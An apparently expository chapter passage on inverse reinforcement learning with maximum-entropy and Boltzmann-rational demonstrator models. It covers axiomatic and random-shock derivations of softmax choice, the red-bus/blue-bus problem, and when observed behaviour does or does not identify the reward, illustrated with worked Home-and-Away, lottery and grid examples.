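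For this to hold over many steps, the shocks must be drawn at each step independently of earlier ones, and they may influence the next state only through the action. The expected value of arriving in a state is then $V$, and the recursion for $Q$ is the same as before. Kang proves for the infinite-horizon case that the two models give every trajectory the same probability, so they cannot be distinguished using any amount of data on states and actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the reward is linear in features, Rust's method and the maximum causal entropy method also follow the same gradient during fitting.

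The entropy bonus has a different meaning here, as the average reward the observer can't see. When the person chooses an action that has probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, its shock averages $-\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a commuter takes the second route one day in ten. The shock for that route averages 2.3 on the days the commuter takes it, and the shock for the usual route averages 0.1 on the other days. The average over all days is 0.33, which is the entropy of a 90–10 split. Rawat and Rust find this easier to believe than a direct concern with entropy, which they see no clear reason for people to have.

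People very plausibly have reasons an observer can't see, but the model's conditions on those reasons are less plausible. A sprained ankle makes walking unattractive for weeks, whereas the model assumes a new, independent shock every morning. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel assumption and the lack of memory restrictive, and say that a large part of their appeal is that they make computation easier. Normally distributed shocks, for example, do not give simple formulas.

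### Axioms for random choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the same equations from rules of consistency. In standard decision theory, a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, but an entropy bonus makes choosing at random between two actions worth more than their average. Pitis resolves this conflict by applying the standard theory only to *chance*, meaning randomness in the environment, and using separate axioms for *choice*. The entropy bonus is then the extra value of being able to choose an action rather than having chance impose one.

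The axioms for choice concern the value $q_a$ of each available action and the value $V$ of the whole menu. Two of them are versions of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the idea that how someone compares two options shouldn't depend on what other options there are. The table lists each axiom with an example of an agent that breaks it.

| Axiom | Requirement | An agent it excludes |
|---|---|---|
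| Expected utility | A gamble run by the environment is worth the average of its outcomes | Someone who values certainty for its own sake |
| Dynamic consistency | Two plans that begin with the same action rank in the same order as their continuations | Someone who plans to save next year but will then prefer to spend |
| Policy IIA | The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values | An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random |
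| Value IIA | An action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it | An agent for whom a random choice is worth only the average of the actions |
| Policy monotonicity | A better action is more likely than a worse one | A perfect optimiser, who never takes either the second-best or the third-best action |
| Value monotonicity | Improving an action never lowers the value of the menu | Someone whose regret grows as the runner-up improves |

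Pitis's theorem covers agents with at least three actions and discount factors below 1, and assumes that the average over the environment's outcomes still applies when each outcome leads to another choice. Under these conditions, an agent that satisfies the first two axioms also satisfies the other four exactly when, for some positive temperature, its policy is the softmax policy and its values obey the soft Bellman equation. The axioms do not determine the temperature.

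The exponential comes from comparing three actions. By policy IIA, the ratio of the probabilities of $a$ and $b$ is some function $\psi(q_a - q_b)$. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ times the ratio of $b$ to $c$ must equal the ratio of $a$ to $c$, so $\psi(d_1)\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1+d_2)$, where $d_1 = q_a - q_b$ and $d_2 = q_b - q_c$. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d) = e^{d/\lambda}$. With only two actions, any increasing rule satisfies the axioms, so they do not establish the formula for someone choosing between two routes.

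The entropy bonus comes from value IIA. Suppose removing an action chosen with probability $p$ lowers the menu's value by $f(p)$. A three-action menu must have the same value whatever order we add its actions in. Pitis shows that this requires $f(p) = -\lambda\ln(1-p)$. Adding up the gains as the menu grows then gives the log-sum-exp.

As a description of people, value IIA is the hardest of these axioms to accept. Many people like having options, but the axiom says that how often they take an option determines exactly how much having it is worth. Pitis calls it a strong assumption that much of the result depends on, and says that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable. The paper does not present the axioms as a description of human psychology. R. Duncan Luce introduced the policy axiom in 1959 to model human choice, but Pitis uses it to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose.

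Rational inattention gives a more psychological account. In a 2015 model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, a person doesn't know what the options are worth, and learning about them takes effort. If the effort is proportional to the information gained, as defined in Claude Shannon's theory, the best strategy leads to softmax choices, weighted by how attractive each option seemed beforehand. Here the randomness really is error, and the temperature is the amount of effort needed per unit of information. But Rawat and Rust point out that this is a model of a single decision. Extending it to a sequence requires keeping track of what the person has learned, which makes the person's beliefs part of the state.

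### Red buses and blue buses

Gérard Debreu raised a well-known counterexample to policy IIA in 1960. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The softmax rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the commuter now takes a bus two-thirds of the time. A real commuter would presumably keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

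In inverse reinforcement learning, the error distorts the inferred reward. An observer who sees the commuter drive 50% of the time and take each bus 25% of the time infers that driving is better than either bus by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ times the temperature, although the commuter is indifferent. If the company then withdraws the blue bus, the observer predicts that the commuter will take the red one a third of the time, but the commuter will actually take it half the time.

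The random-shock derivation assumes that the options' shocks are independent. This assumption fails for the two buses because whatever makes one attractive on a particular morning also applies to the other. Pitis gives an example in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax rule gives the ten paraphrases together about 91% of the probability and the one distinct response 9%.

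The usual reply is McFadden's *nested logit* model, which groups similar options together. The commuter first chooses between driving and taking a bus, then chooses a colour of bus. If both choices have the same temperature $\lambda$, the soft value of "bus" includes a bonus of $\lambda\ln 2$ for the choice of colour, and the buses still get two thirds. Nested logit therefore uses a lower temperature for the choice within the group. If it is half the temperature of the first choice, the buses' share falls to 59%, and as it approaches zero the share approaches one half. But the observer has to decide in advance which options are similar and how similar they are.

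The same problem affects routes through a map. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third of the probability. A Boltzmann-rational traveller chooses evenly at each fork, so the separate path gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues, who applied their model to taxi routes in the 2008 paper, consider the equal shares an advantage because paths with the same reward should be equally likely. But if the two paths that begin together share most of their length, they are near-duplicates, like the red bus and the blue bus, and the Boltzmann-rational shares are more believable. Which model is better here depends on how different the paths seem to the traveller, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

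An observer can test policy IIA, unlike the claim that a person values randomness. Pitis suggests checking whether the ratio of two options' probabilities changes when other options are added or removed.

### The same choices, read differently

Pitis takes the agreement between so many derivations as evidence that the softmax form is structurally important. It is weaker evidence about people, because the derivations make different assumptions about how people choose. One assumes that people always choose what they most prefer but that their tastes change, another that they make mistakes because attention takes effort, and a third that they value having a choice. The feature-matching argument doesn't describe how people choose.

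The reason a person's choices vary matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward. If a commuter chooses the first of two routes 90% of the time, the inferred reward for that route is 2.2 higher at a temperature of 1. A machine might then pick the first route every day on the commuter's behalf. If the commuter's other choices were mistakes, the commuter gains an average of 0.22 per day. If they reflected private tastes, the commuter loses an average of 0.11 per day, because the machine ignores the days when the second route was better. The loss is the same if the commuter values randomness itself. The observed choices are identical in all three cases, so they aren't enough to determine whether the machine is helping.

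The model still gives sensible forecasts when an observer knows only averages, and it is a reasonable approximation when the options are distinct and the person's unseen reasons change quickly. These can be good reasons to use it, but treating its reward as what the person wants requires evidence that the derivations don't provide.

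## Which policies are optimal for some reward, and what those rewards share

The maximum-entropy model rules out very little behaviour, so it is hard to test by looking for behaviour it excludes. When the reward may change over time, every full-support policy (one that gives each action a probability above zero) is optimal for infinitely many rewards, and a single formula gives all of them.

### Solving for the reward

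The soft recursion starts with a reward and produces a policy. To go the other way, take logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy, which gives $\lambda\ln\pi^*_t(a\mid s) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)$. Then write out $Q_t$ and solve for the reward:

$$r_t(s,a) = \lambda\ln\pi^*_t(a\mid s) + V_t(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

Someone who knew the policy and the soft values could read off the reward. An observer knows only the policy. Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can fill in any soft values at all and still get a reward for which the policy is optimal. Shehab and colleagues state the result for a time-varying policy and a finite horizon. Let $\bar\pi$ be the observed policy, with full support, and let $v_t(s)$ be any function with $v_T = 0$. Then

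$$r_t(s,a) = \lambda\ln\bar\pi_t(a\mid s) + v_t(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s')$$

is the only reward for which $\bar\pi$ is optimal in every state at every step and the soft values are $v$. (If the final state carries a known reward, $v_T$ is that reward instead of zero.)

To prove that this reward works, run the recursion on it. At the end, $V_T = v_T$. Now suppose that $V_{t+1} = v_{t+1}$. The expected future value in $Q_t$ cancels the last term of the reward, which leaves

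$$Q_t(s,a) = \lambda\ln\bar\pi_t(a\mid s) + v_t(s).$$

The soft value at step $t$ is therefore

$$V_t(s) = \lambda\ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)/\lambda} = v_t(s) + \lambda\ln\sum_a\bar\pi_t(a\mid s) = v_t(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal policy is $e^{(Q_t - V_t)/\lambda} = \bar\pi_t$, as required, and by induction the same holds at every earlier step. No other reward works, because any reward that makes $\bar\pi$ optimal with soft values $v$ has to satisfy the equation we started from.

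The words "in every state" matter because if the demonstrator always starts at Home, nobody finds out what it would do Away at the first step, and the reward there can be anything. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. In that version, the reward can also be anything in situations that have probability zero.

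With an infinite horizon and a policy that stays fixed over time, the formula is the same without the time indices. Substituting this reward into the infinite-horizon soft value equation again reduces the right-hand side to $v(s)$. So $v$ solves the equation, and by the argument given earlier it is the only solution when $\gamma < 1$.

### One free number per state and time step

With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps, a reward is a list of $nmT$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state have to sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(m-1)T$ independent numbers. The other $nT$ numbers needed to determine the reward are the soft values. In Shehab and colleagues' 25-square grid, a reward has 6,250 numbers. An exactly known policy removes 5,000 degrees of freedom and leaves 1,250. With an infinite horizon and a reward that doesn't change over time, one number per state remains free,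 or 25 in a grid of that size.

An observer can learn from the policy how the actions in a state compare, counting everything that follows from them. The observer cannot learn from it how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much comes from the states it leads to, which is the split that the free numbers describe.

Suppose $r$ and $r'$ are both *compatible* rewards, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for both, and their soft values are $v$ and $v'$. Let $u = v' - v$. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

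$$r'_t(s,a) - r_t(s,a) = u_t(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u_{t+1}(s').$$

The demonstrator receives $u_t(s)$ in state $s$, but any action that might lead there has already reduced its reward by the discounted expected value of $u_t$. Going to a state with a high $u$ therefore brings no net gain.

Changes of this kind are called *potential shaping*, and they come from work on speeding up learning. A programmer who wants a robot to reach a goal might add a bonus for each step towards it. If steps away carry no penalty, the robot can collect more by going back and forth than by arriving. Potential shaping avoids this problem by assigning each state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adding a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, the bonuses along a walk that returns to its starting state sum to zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*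 (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that were not differences of a potential. In the formula above, the potential is $-u$, and the bonus is an average over next states because the reward depends only on the state and action.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, for perfect optimisers, shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when we know nothing about the environment. In a known environment, many other changes can also preserve it, because a perfect optimiser's behaviour doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. With a maximum-entropy demonstrator, if the observer knows the environment and the temperature, the reward is ambiguous only up to potential shaping. Rescaling is ruled out because doubling the reward would make the demonstrator less random. If the observer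 doesn't know the temperature, the overall scale of the reward is also undetermined.

### Almost any behaviour fits

The simplest compatible reward comes from setting $v = 0$ everywhere:

$$r_t(s,a) = \lambda\ln\bar\pi_t(a\mid s).$$

Any full-support policy is optimal if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. For example, a commuter might choose a route by rolling a die and looking up the result in a table that changes every day. This commuter exactly maximises reward plus entropy, for a reward that also changes every day.

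Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward "myopic". Its soft values are all zero, so the demonstrator can ignore the future. They also prove that fitting rewards of this form with a standard maximum-entropy method is equivalent to fitting the action probabilities directly. An observer who places no restrictions on the reward can therefore end up with one that only restates the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues conclude that recovering just any compatible reward is "not particularly meaningful".

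With an infinite horizon, a stationary reward, meaning one that doesn't change over time, can explain any stationary policy with full support. With a finite horizon, assuming that the reward is stationary rules out some policies.

People also respond to what happened earlier. If the state records only where a diner is today, a diner who rarely eats at the same café two days running isn't following a policy in the sense used so far. We can include such behavior by defining the state as the whole history of places and actions. The next history is the present one plus an action and its outcome, so its probabilities depend only on the present history and the action, as a Markov decision process requires. The theorem then covers any way of choosing actions, whether by a person, a mouse or a program that writes text word by word, as long as every action has a nonzero probability after every history.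 The length of the history also gives the time, so the reward needs no separate time index. However, no history occurs twice in one run, so the observer can't estimate the probabilities by counting repeat visits.

Good fit is therefore no evidence for the model when the reward is unrestricted. Skalse and Abate point out that every full-support policy is also Boltzmann-rational for some reward, so behaviour in a single environment can't distinguish the two models unless we assume something about the reward. To test a model, an observer has to assume that the reward stays the same while something else changes. Pitis's suggested test, adding or removing options, needs this assumption because otherwise a new reward could explain why a commuter's habits change when the blue bus arrives.

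The exception is a policy that never takes some available action. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so at a positive temperature no finite reward can make an action's probability zero. Either the action has a reward of minus infinity, or the temperature is zero and the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser.

No finite amount of data can show that an action has probability zero. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to assign a small positive probability to an action that never appears in the data. The exact probability can matter a great deal. At a temperature of 1, assigning one in a million instead of one in a hundred lowers the action's inferred $Q$ by 9.2 relative to the other actions.

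### Home and Away in reverse

In the two-step Home and Away example, the demonstrator gets 1 for each step that begins at Home. We call this the *Home reward*. An observer who knows only the resulting policy can set $v = 0$ and derive a different reward, the *act reward*.

| Step | Place | Action | Probability | Home reward | Act reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Home | Stay | 0.731 | 1 | −0.313 |
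| First | Home | Move | 0.269 | 1 | −1.313 |
| First | Away | Stay | 0.269 | 0 | −1.313 |
| First | Away | Move | 0.731 | 0 | −0.313 |
| Last | Home | Either | 0.5 | 1 | −0.693 |
| Last | Away | Either | 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 |

If we put the Home reward's soft values into the formula, we recover the Home reward. For staying at Home at the first step, $-0.313 + 3.006 - 1.693 = 1$. For moving Away from Home, $-1.313 + 3.006 - 0.693 = 1$.

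A demonstrator with the act reward gets nothing from being at Home. At the first step, it values the act of staying when it is at Home, or moving when it is Away, by 1 more than the alternative. At the last step, it is indifferent. The numbers are negative only because we set the soft values to zero, which makes the expected reward cancel the entropy bonus. Adding a constant at each step gives a compatible reward that is easier to interpret, with 1 for the first-step action that ends at Home and 0 for everything else. So we can't tell from this behaviour whether the demonstrator wants to be at Home or likes heading there. It could also be any mixture of the two, because an average of two compatible rewards is also compatible.

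### What compatible rewards agree on

Although these two rewards describe different wants, they agree on how much better one policy is than another. To see why, take any policy $\pi$, which need not be the observed one, and add up the reward formula along its trajectories with the usual discounts. The soft value subtracted at one step has the same expectation as the one added at the next, so everything cancels except the first. With $v_T = 0$, the expected total reward is

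$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[v_0(s_0)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\ln\bar\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Choosing a different compatible reward can change only the first term, which is the same for every policy $\pi$ because the policy has no influence on where the demonstrator starts. All compatible rewards therefore give the same difference in expected total reward between any two policies, and so rank all policies in the same order.

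For a demonstrator that starts at Home, the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Expected total, Home reward | Expected total, act reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | −1.006 |
| The observed policy | 1.731 | −1.275 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 1.5 | −1.506 |
| Always move | 1 | −2.006 |

The totals differ by 3.006 in every row because the soft value of starting at Home is 3.006 under the Home reward and zero under the act reward.

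If outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the formula implies that the best plan from a given starting state is the trajectory the demonstrator is most likely to follow. The diner from earlier chooses the second café 56% of the time, but the most likely complete meal is still the best dish, which is at the first café. It has a probability of 34%, against 28% for each dish at the second. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 0.2, which equals the difference between the dishes' rewards of 1.2 and 1. An observer could therefore tell which meal is best, and by how much, from the probabilities without solving for a reward.

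Whether ambiguity about the reward matters depends on what the observer wants to use the reward for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare the changes to the reward that leave each source of data unaffected with those that leave each use of the reward unaffected. If a change affects neither the data nor the intended use, failing to detect it is harmless.

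Skalse and Abate apply this idea to the maximum-entropy model with an infinite horizon. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the present state and action. Besides potential shaping, an observer then can't detect shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep the action's average reward the same. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, so Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity unproblematic when the demonstrator fits the model and the reward is used in the same environment. They show that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves the same ambiguity. A perfect optimiser leaves more, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently, unless there is only one state with two actions.

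The agreement covers only averages, not particular outcomes, when the environment is random. The lottery player from earlier buys a ticket 29% of the time at a temperature of 1, when winning is worth 10, losing is worth −1 and the chance of winning is 1%. Someone who doesn't care about winning but finds buying a ticket unpleasant, with a reward of −0.89 per ticket, would behave the same way. Under both rewards, it is better on average to buy fewer tickets. But buying a ticket and winning is much better than not buying one under the first reward, and worse under the second.

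Compatible rewards can also differ in how much better one starting state is than another. With the Home reward, a demonstrator that starts at Home is better off by 1 than one that starts Away, but with the act reward the two are equally well off. We therefore can't tell from the demonstrator's policy whether moving it to Home before the first step would benefit it.

### When the environment changes

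The two rewards produce identical behaviour in the original environment but opposite behaviour if we swap the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" leads to the other place and "move" keeps the demonstrator where it is. With the Home reward, the demonstrator at Home now chooses "move" with probability 0.731, which keeps it there. With the act reward, it still chooses "stay" with probability 0.731, which now takes it Away.

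The two rewards also rank policies in opposite orders. If the demonstrator starts at Home and has a probability $q$ of remaining there after the first step, its expected total is $1+q$ under the Home reward and $-1.006-q$ under the act reward. A machine that optimised the act reward on behalf of someone who wanted to be at Home would choose the worst possible policy for that person.

Agreement fails because the formula for a compatible reward contains the old environment dynamics. Let $P'$ be the new transition probabilities. We can write the difference between two rewards that were compatible in the old environment as

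$$r'_t - r_t = \Big(u_t - \gamma\sum_{s'}P'u_{t+1}\Big) + \gamma\sum_{s'}(P'-P)\,u_{t+1}.$$

The part in brackets is potential shaping for the new environment, so it has no effect on behaviour there. The last term is a real additional reward for actions that have become more likely to lead to states with a high $u$. In the example, it adds 1 to the action that now leads from Home to Away and subtracts 1 from the action that now keeps the demonstrator at Home, which turns an advantage of 1 for remaining at Home into a disadvantage of 1.

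A small change can be enough, because $u$ can be as large as we like. If we don't know how the lottery player feels about winning and losing, we can infer from the purchases only that buying a ticket is worth −0.89 on average. Here are three of the possibilities and what each implies if the chance of winning rises from 1% to 2%.

| Reward for winning | Reward for losing | Chance of buying at 1% odds | Chance of buying at 2% odds |
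|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 29% | 31% |
| 1,000 | −11 | 29% | above 99.9% |
| −1,000 | 9.2 | 29% | below 0.1% |

Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, even for one action in one state, some rewards that were compatible before the change rank policies in opposite orders. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state. A new discount factor $\gamma'$ adds a reward of $(\gamma'-\gamma)\sum_{s'} P u_{t+1}$, which can also be any size.

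These results describe what an observer can guarantee when every reward is possible, including those few people would take seriously, such as one in which someone who buys lottery tickets hates winning. The guarantees improve under further conditions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which a reward inferred from one expert still works after small changes in the environment, and another under which a reward inferred from experts in sufficiently different environments works after any change. Because demonstrations are expensive, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which environments to watch the expert in, and so need fewer demonstrations.

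### Choosing a reward for a particular use

An observer who can't get more data must still decide how to use the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much harm this could do. Skalse and colleagues identify uses for which the choice makes no difference, but Lazzati and Metelli object that this approach doesn't measure the harm when the choice does matter. Skalse and Abate measure that harm with a distance between rewards that bounds the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

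Lazzati and Metelli ask the observer to specify the use in advance, as a set of possible decisions $x$ and a loss $L(r,x)$ for making decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$. The decision might be a policy for a new environment, with the loss being how far it falls short of the best policy. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the data, they recommend the decision with the smallest worst-case loss,

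$$\min_x\,\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

This expression measures how uninformative the data are for that use. If its value is too high, the observer should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

For example, suppose we want to know how much better it is for a demonstrator that starts at Home to stay there than to leave at the first step. In the original environment, the answer is 1 for every compatible reward, so the worst-case error is zero. After we swap the effects of the actions, the answer is $2d - 1$, where $d$ is how much more the last step is worth at Home than Away. The Home reward has $d = 1$ and the act reward has $d = 0$. If we limit rewards to between 0 and 1, as Lazzati and Metelli do, $d$ ranges from 0 to 1 across the compatible rewards, so the answer ranges from −1 to 1. The safest estimate is 0, with a worst-case error of 1. An estimate based on an arbitrary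 compatible reward could be wrong by 2.

If a machine has to choose for the demonstrator in the changed environment, under the same rule it would toss a coin between staying at Home and leaving. The worst-case loss is then 0.5, compared with 1 for choosing either option with certainty. This is a reasonable way to limit the loss, but the machine still doesn't know which option the demonstrator would prefer.

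Sometimes the observer must choose a reward before knowing how it will be used. Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest choice may then be a reward that doesn't fit the data. The safest choice is the centre of the set of candidate rewards, as measured by the loss, and that centre can lie outside the set, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring.

They also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest preference that the remaining rewards allow and returns the midpoint. In their simulation, a road has three lanes, and a person called Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. Without knowing these values, the algorithm has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, which is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, made up of demonstrations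 and comparisons, the remaining rewards allow answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice among the remaining rewards could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to establish which policy Alice prefers.

A worst-case rule also depends heavily on which rewards the observer considers. In the exchanged Home and Away environment, letting rewards range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 raises the worst-case error from 1 to 3, although the demonstrator's behaviour is the same. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the rewards that fit. An observer who thinks people are more likely to value being at home than the act of going there could give the Home reward more weight, but that judgement could not come from the observed policy.

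## Assumptions that single out one reward

With a finite horizon, an exactly known policy determines the reward except for one free number per state and time step, the soft value. An observer who wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment has to determine those numbers some other way. One option is to assume that the reward is the same at every time step, that it depends only on the state, or that its value for one action is known. Another is to observe behaviour under the same reward in two sets of conditions. Some of these assumptions fit almost any behaviour, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them than for the ones that observed behaviour can contradict.

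### A reward that stays the same

In the two-step Home and Away example, suppose the reward is *time-constant*, meaning the same function of place and action at both steps. Nothing follows the last step, so the choice there depends only on the reward. The demonstrator stays or moves with equal probability in both places, so the two actions must have equal rewards, say $r_H$ at Home and $r_A$ Away. The soft values at the last step are then $r_H + \ln 2$ and $r_A + \ln 2$. At the first step, staying at Home is therefore better than moving by $r_H - r_A$. This difference equals the log of the observed odds, 0.731 to 0.269, which is 1. The observer therefore recovers the Home reward, up to an additive constant. The assumption rules out the act reward, which favours heading Home at the first step but not at the last.

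Some policies don't fit any time-constant reward. Suppose the demonstrator chooses "stay" with probability 0.731 at the first step in both places, and still flips a coin at the last step. The coin flips again require equal rewards for the two actions in each place. The preference for staying at Home then requires Home to be worth 1 more than Away, but the preference for staying at Away requires the opposite, so no time-constant reward explains both.

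Most policies are not optimal for any time-constant reward. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps, a policy has $Tn(m-1)$ free parameters. A time-constant reward has $nm$ parameters, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the optimal policy, so it can account for at most $nm-1$. With at least two steps and two actions, the policy always has more free parameters than the reward can account for. In the 25-square grid with five actions and 50 steps, the counts are 5,000 and 124. A close fit with a time-constant reward is therefore some evidence for the model, but a close fit with an unrestricted time-varying reward is not.

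*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) establishes when the assumption determines the reward in deterministic environments. Without discounting, and from a single starting state, the probabilities of whole trajectories reveal the differences in their total reward. The observer needs enough different trajectories to split those totals into rewards for single steps.

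Cao and colleagues extend the result to random outcomes. Let $w(s)$ be the soft value of state $s$ at the last step. If the observer knew these $n$ numbers, the last-step policy would give the reward, and a time-constant reward is the same at every earlier step. To find them, take any plan, meaning a fixed list of actions, and add up the reward formula along it from the starting state $s_0$. The result is

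$$v_0(s_0) = \sum_s N(s)\,w(s) + \text{terms the observer knows},$$

where $N(s)$ is the expected discounted number of steps that begin in $s$ under that plan. Every plan gives an equation in the same unknowns.

Cao and colleagues need two conditions. *Full access* means that the demonstrator could be in any state at the last step, so the observer sees a final choice in each one. *Full action rank* means that $n$ of the plans have linearly independent lists of $N(s)$, so that none of these lists is a combination of the others. If both conditions hold, at most one time-constant reward fits, up to a constant. If there is full access but not full action rank, other rewards fit too. (The observer must also know the reward for the final state.)

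Their example has three states. From A the demonstrator can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. These are three of the possible seven-step walks from A.

| Where the seven steps begin | Steps in A | Steps in B | Steps in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The last steps of the walks are in C, B and A, so there is full access. Without discounting, the $N(s)$ are the counts in the table. The table's three rows are linearly independent, so the observer can solve for the reward.

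A general formula in the paper guarantees that a horizon of seven steps will work, but five are enough here. Four are too few because every four-step walk from A spends exactly two steps in A, so adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting 1 in B and C leaves every walk's total unchanged.

In some environments, no horizon is long enough to determine the reward. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every action leads to a neighbouring square, the colour of the demonstrator's square at each step depends only on the starting square, so behaviour can't show whether black squares are worth more than white ones. Kim and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments where the demonstrator can get from any situation to any other, a long enough horizon determines the reward if and only if the lengths of all possible loops have no common factor above 1. A single square where the demonstrator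 can stand still is enough, because it creates a loop of length 1. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze of cheeses, scents and traps should give the mouse the option of staying put.

Random outcomes can also hide the reward. In another example from Cao and colleagues, every action leads to a uniformly random state, so the demonstrator chooses actions uniformly even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest. They show that the results for deterministic outcomes carry over to random ones if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as possible next states.

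The assumption that the reward stays constant over time works because behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. With an infinite horizon, behaviour under such a reward never changes, so the assumption leaves one number per state undetermined.

For people, a time-constant reward is plausible over a short task if the state includes factors such as hunger and tiredness. It is harder to be sure that the observer has modelled the end of the task correctly. Suppose that being at Home is also worth 1 after the last step. The demonstrator then heads Home with probability 0.731 at both steps. An observer who assumes that the final state is worth nothing will find a time-constant reward that fits perfectly, but it will assign 1 to heading Home and 0 to being there. People who lose interest towards the end of an experiment cause a similar problem, because the method attributes the change in their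 behaviour to the deadline. Shehab and colleagues relax the assumption of a time-constant reward, allowing rewards that change rarely or depend on a few shared features.

### A reward that depends only on the state

Many writers assume instead that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, not on the action. In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine gave a condition under which this assumption determines the reward. Cao and colleagues later corrected and extended that condition.

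Take an infinite horizon and a policy that stays fixed over time. If the reward is the same for every action in a state, one action can be better than another only because of where it leads. Choose any action $a_0$ as a baseline. Subtracting the reward formula for $a_0$ from the formula for another action $a$ gives

$$\lambda\ln\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a_0\mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a_0)\big)\,v(s').$$

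Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some $v$ solves these equations in every state and for every action. An observer can check this with linear algebra. There are $n(m-1)$ equations but effectively only $n-1$ unknowns, because adding a constant to $v$ has no effect. So again, most policies have no state-only reward that fits them.

In Home and Away with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, both equations have the right-hand side $0.9\,(v(H)-v(A))$ when written for the action that leads Home. A state-only reward therefore exists only if the demonstrator heads Home with the same probability from both places. Under the Home reward, that probability is 0.711 from both. The log-odds are 0.9, so $v(H)-v(A)=1$, and the reward formula then gives Home a reward 1 higher than Away's.

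The solution is unique up to a constant if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value. This condition fails, for example, when there are three states, Good, Middle and Bad, and in each the demonstrator can play safe, which leads to Middle, or gamble, which leads to Good or Bad with equal probability. Its choices depend on how the average of the rewards in Good and Bad compares with the reward in Middle. Adding 1 to the reward in Good and subtracting 1 from the reward in Bad doesn't change that average, so the behaviour stays the same.

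The 2018 condition was easier to picture. Two states are linked if the demonstrator could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition was that all states are linked. Cao and colleagues point out that the original statement was imprecise about the role of actions, and that the condition is not sufficient on some readings. If there is only one action and every transition is possible, all states are linked, but the demonstrator makes no choices to learn from. The three states in the gambling example are linked too. In the corrected version, linking all the states is necessary and sufficient if outcomes are certain, or if each state has enough actions with independent effects, in the same sense as before. The chessboard grid does not meet the condition because no black square is linked to a white one.

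People's rewards probably don't depend only on the state, since people also care about effort and how they do things. The existence test can miss this. For example, a demonstrator that gets a reward of 0.9 for each action that leads Home, and nothing for being there, heads Home with probability 0.711 from both places. It passes the test, and the observer wrongly infers a reward of 1 for being at Home.

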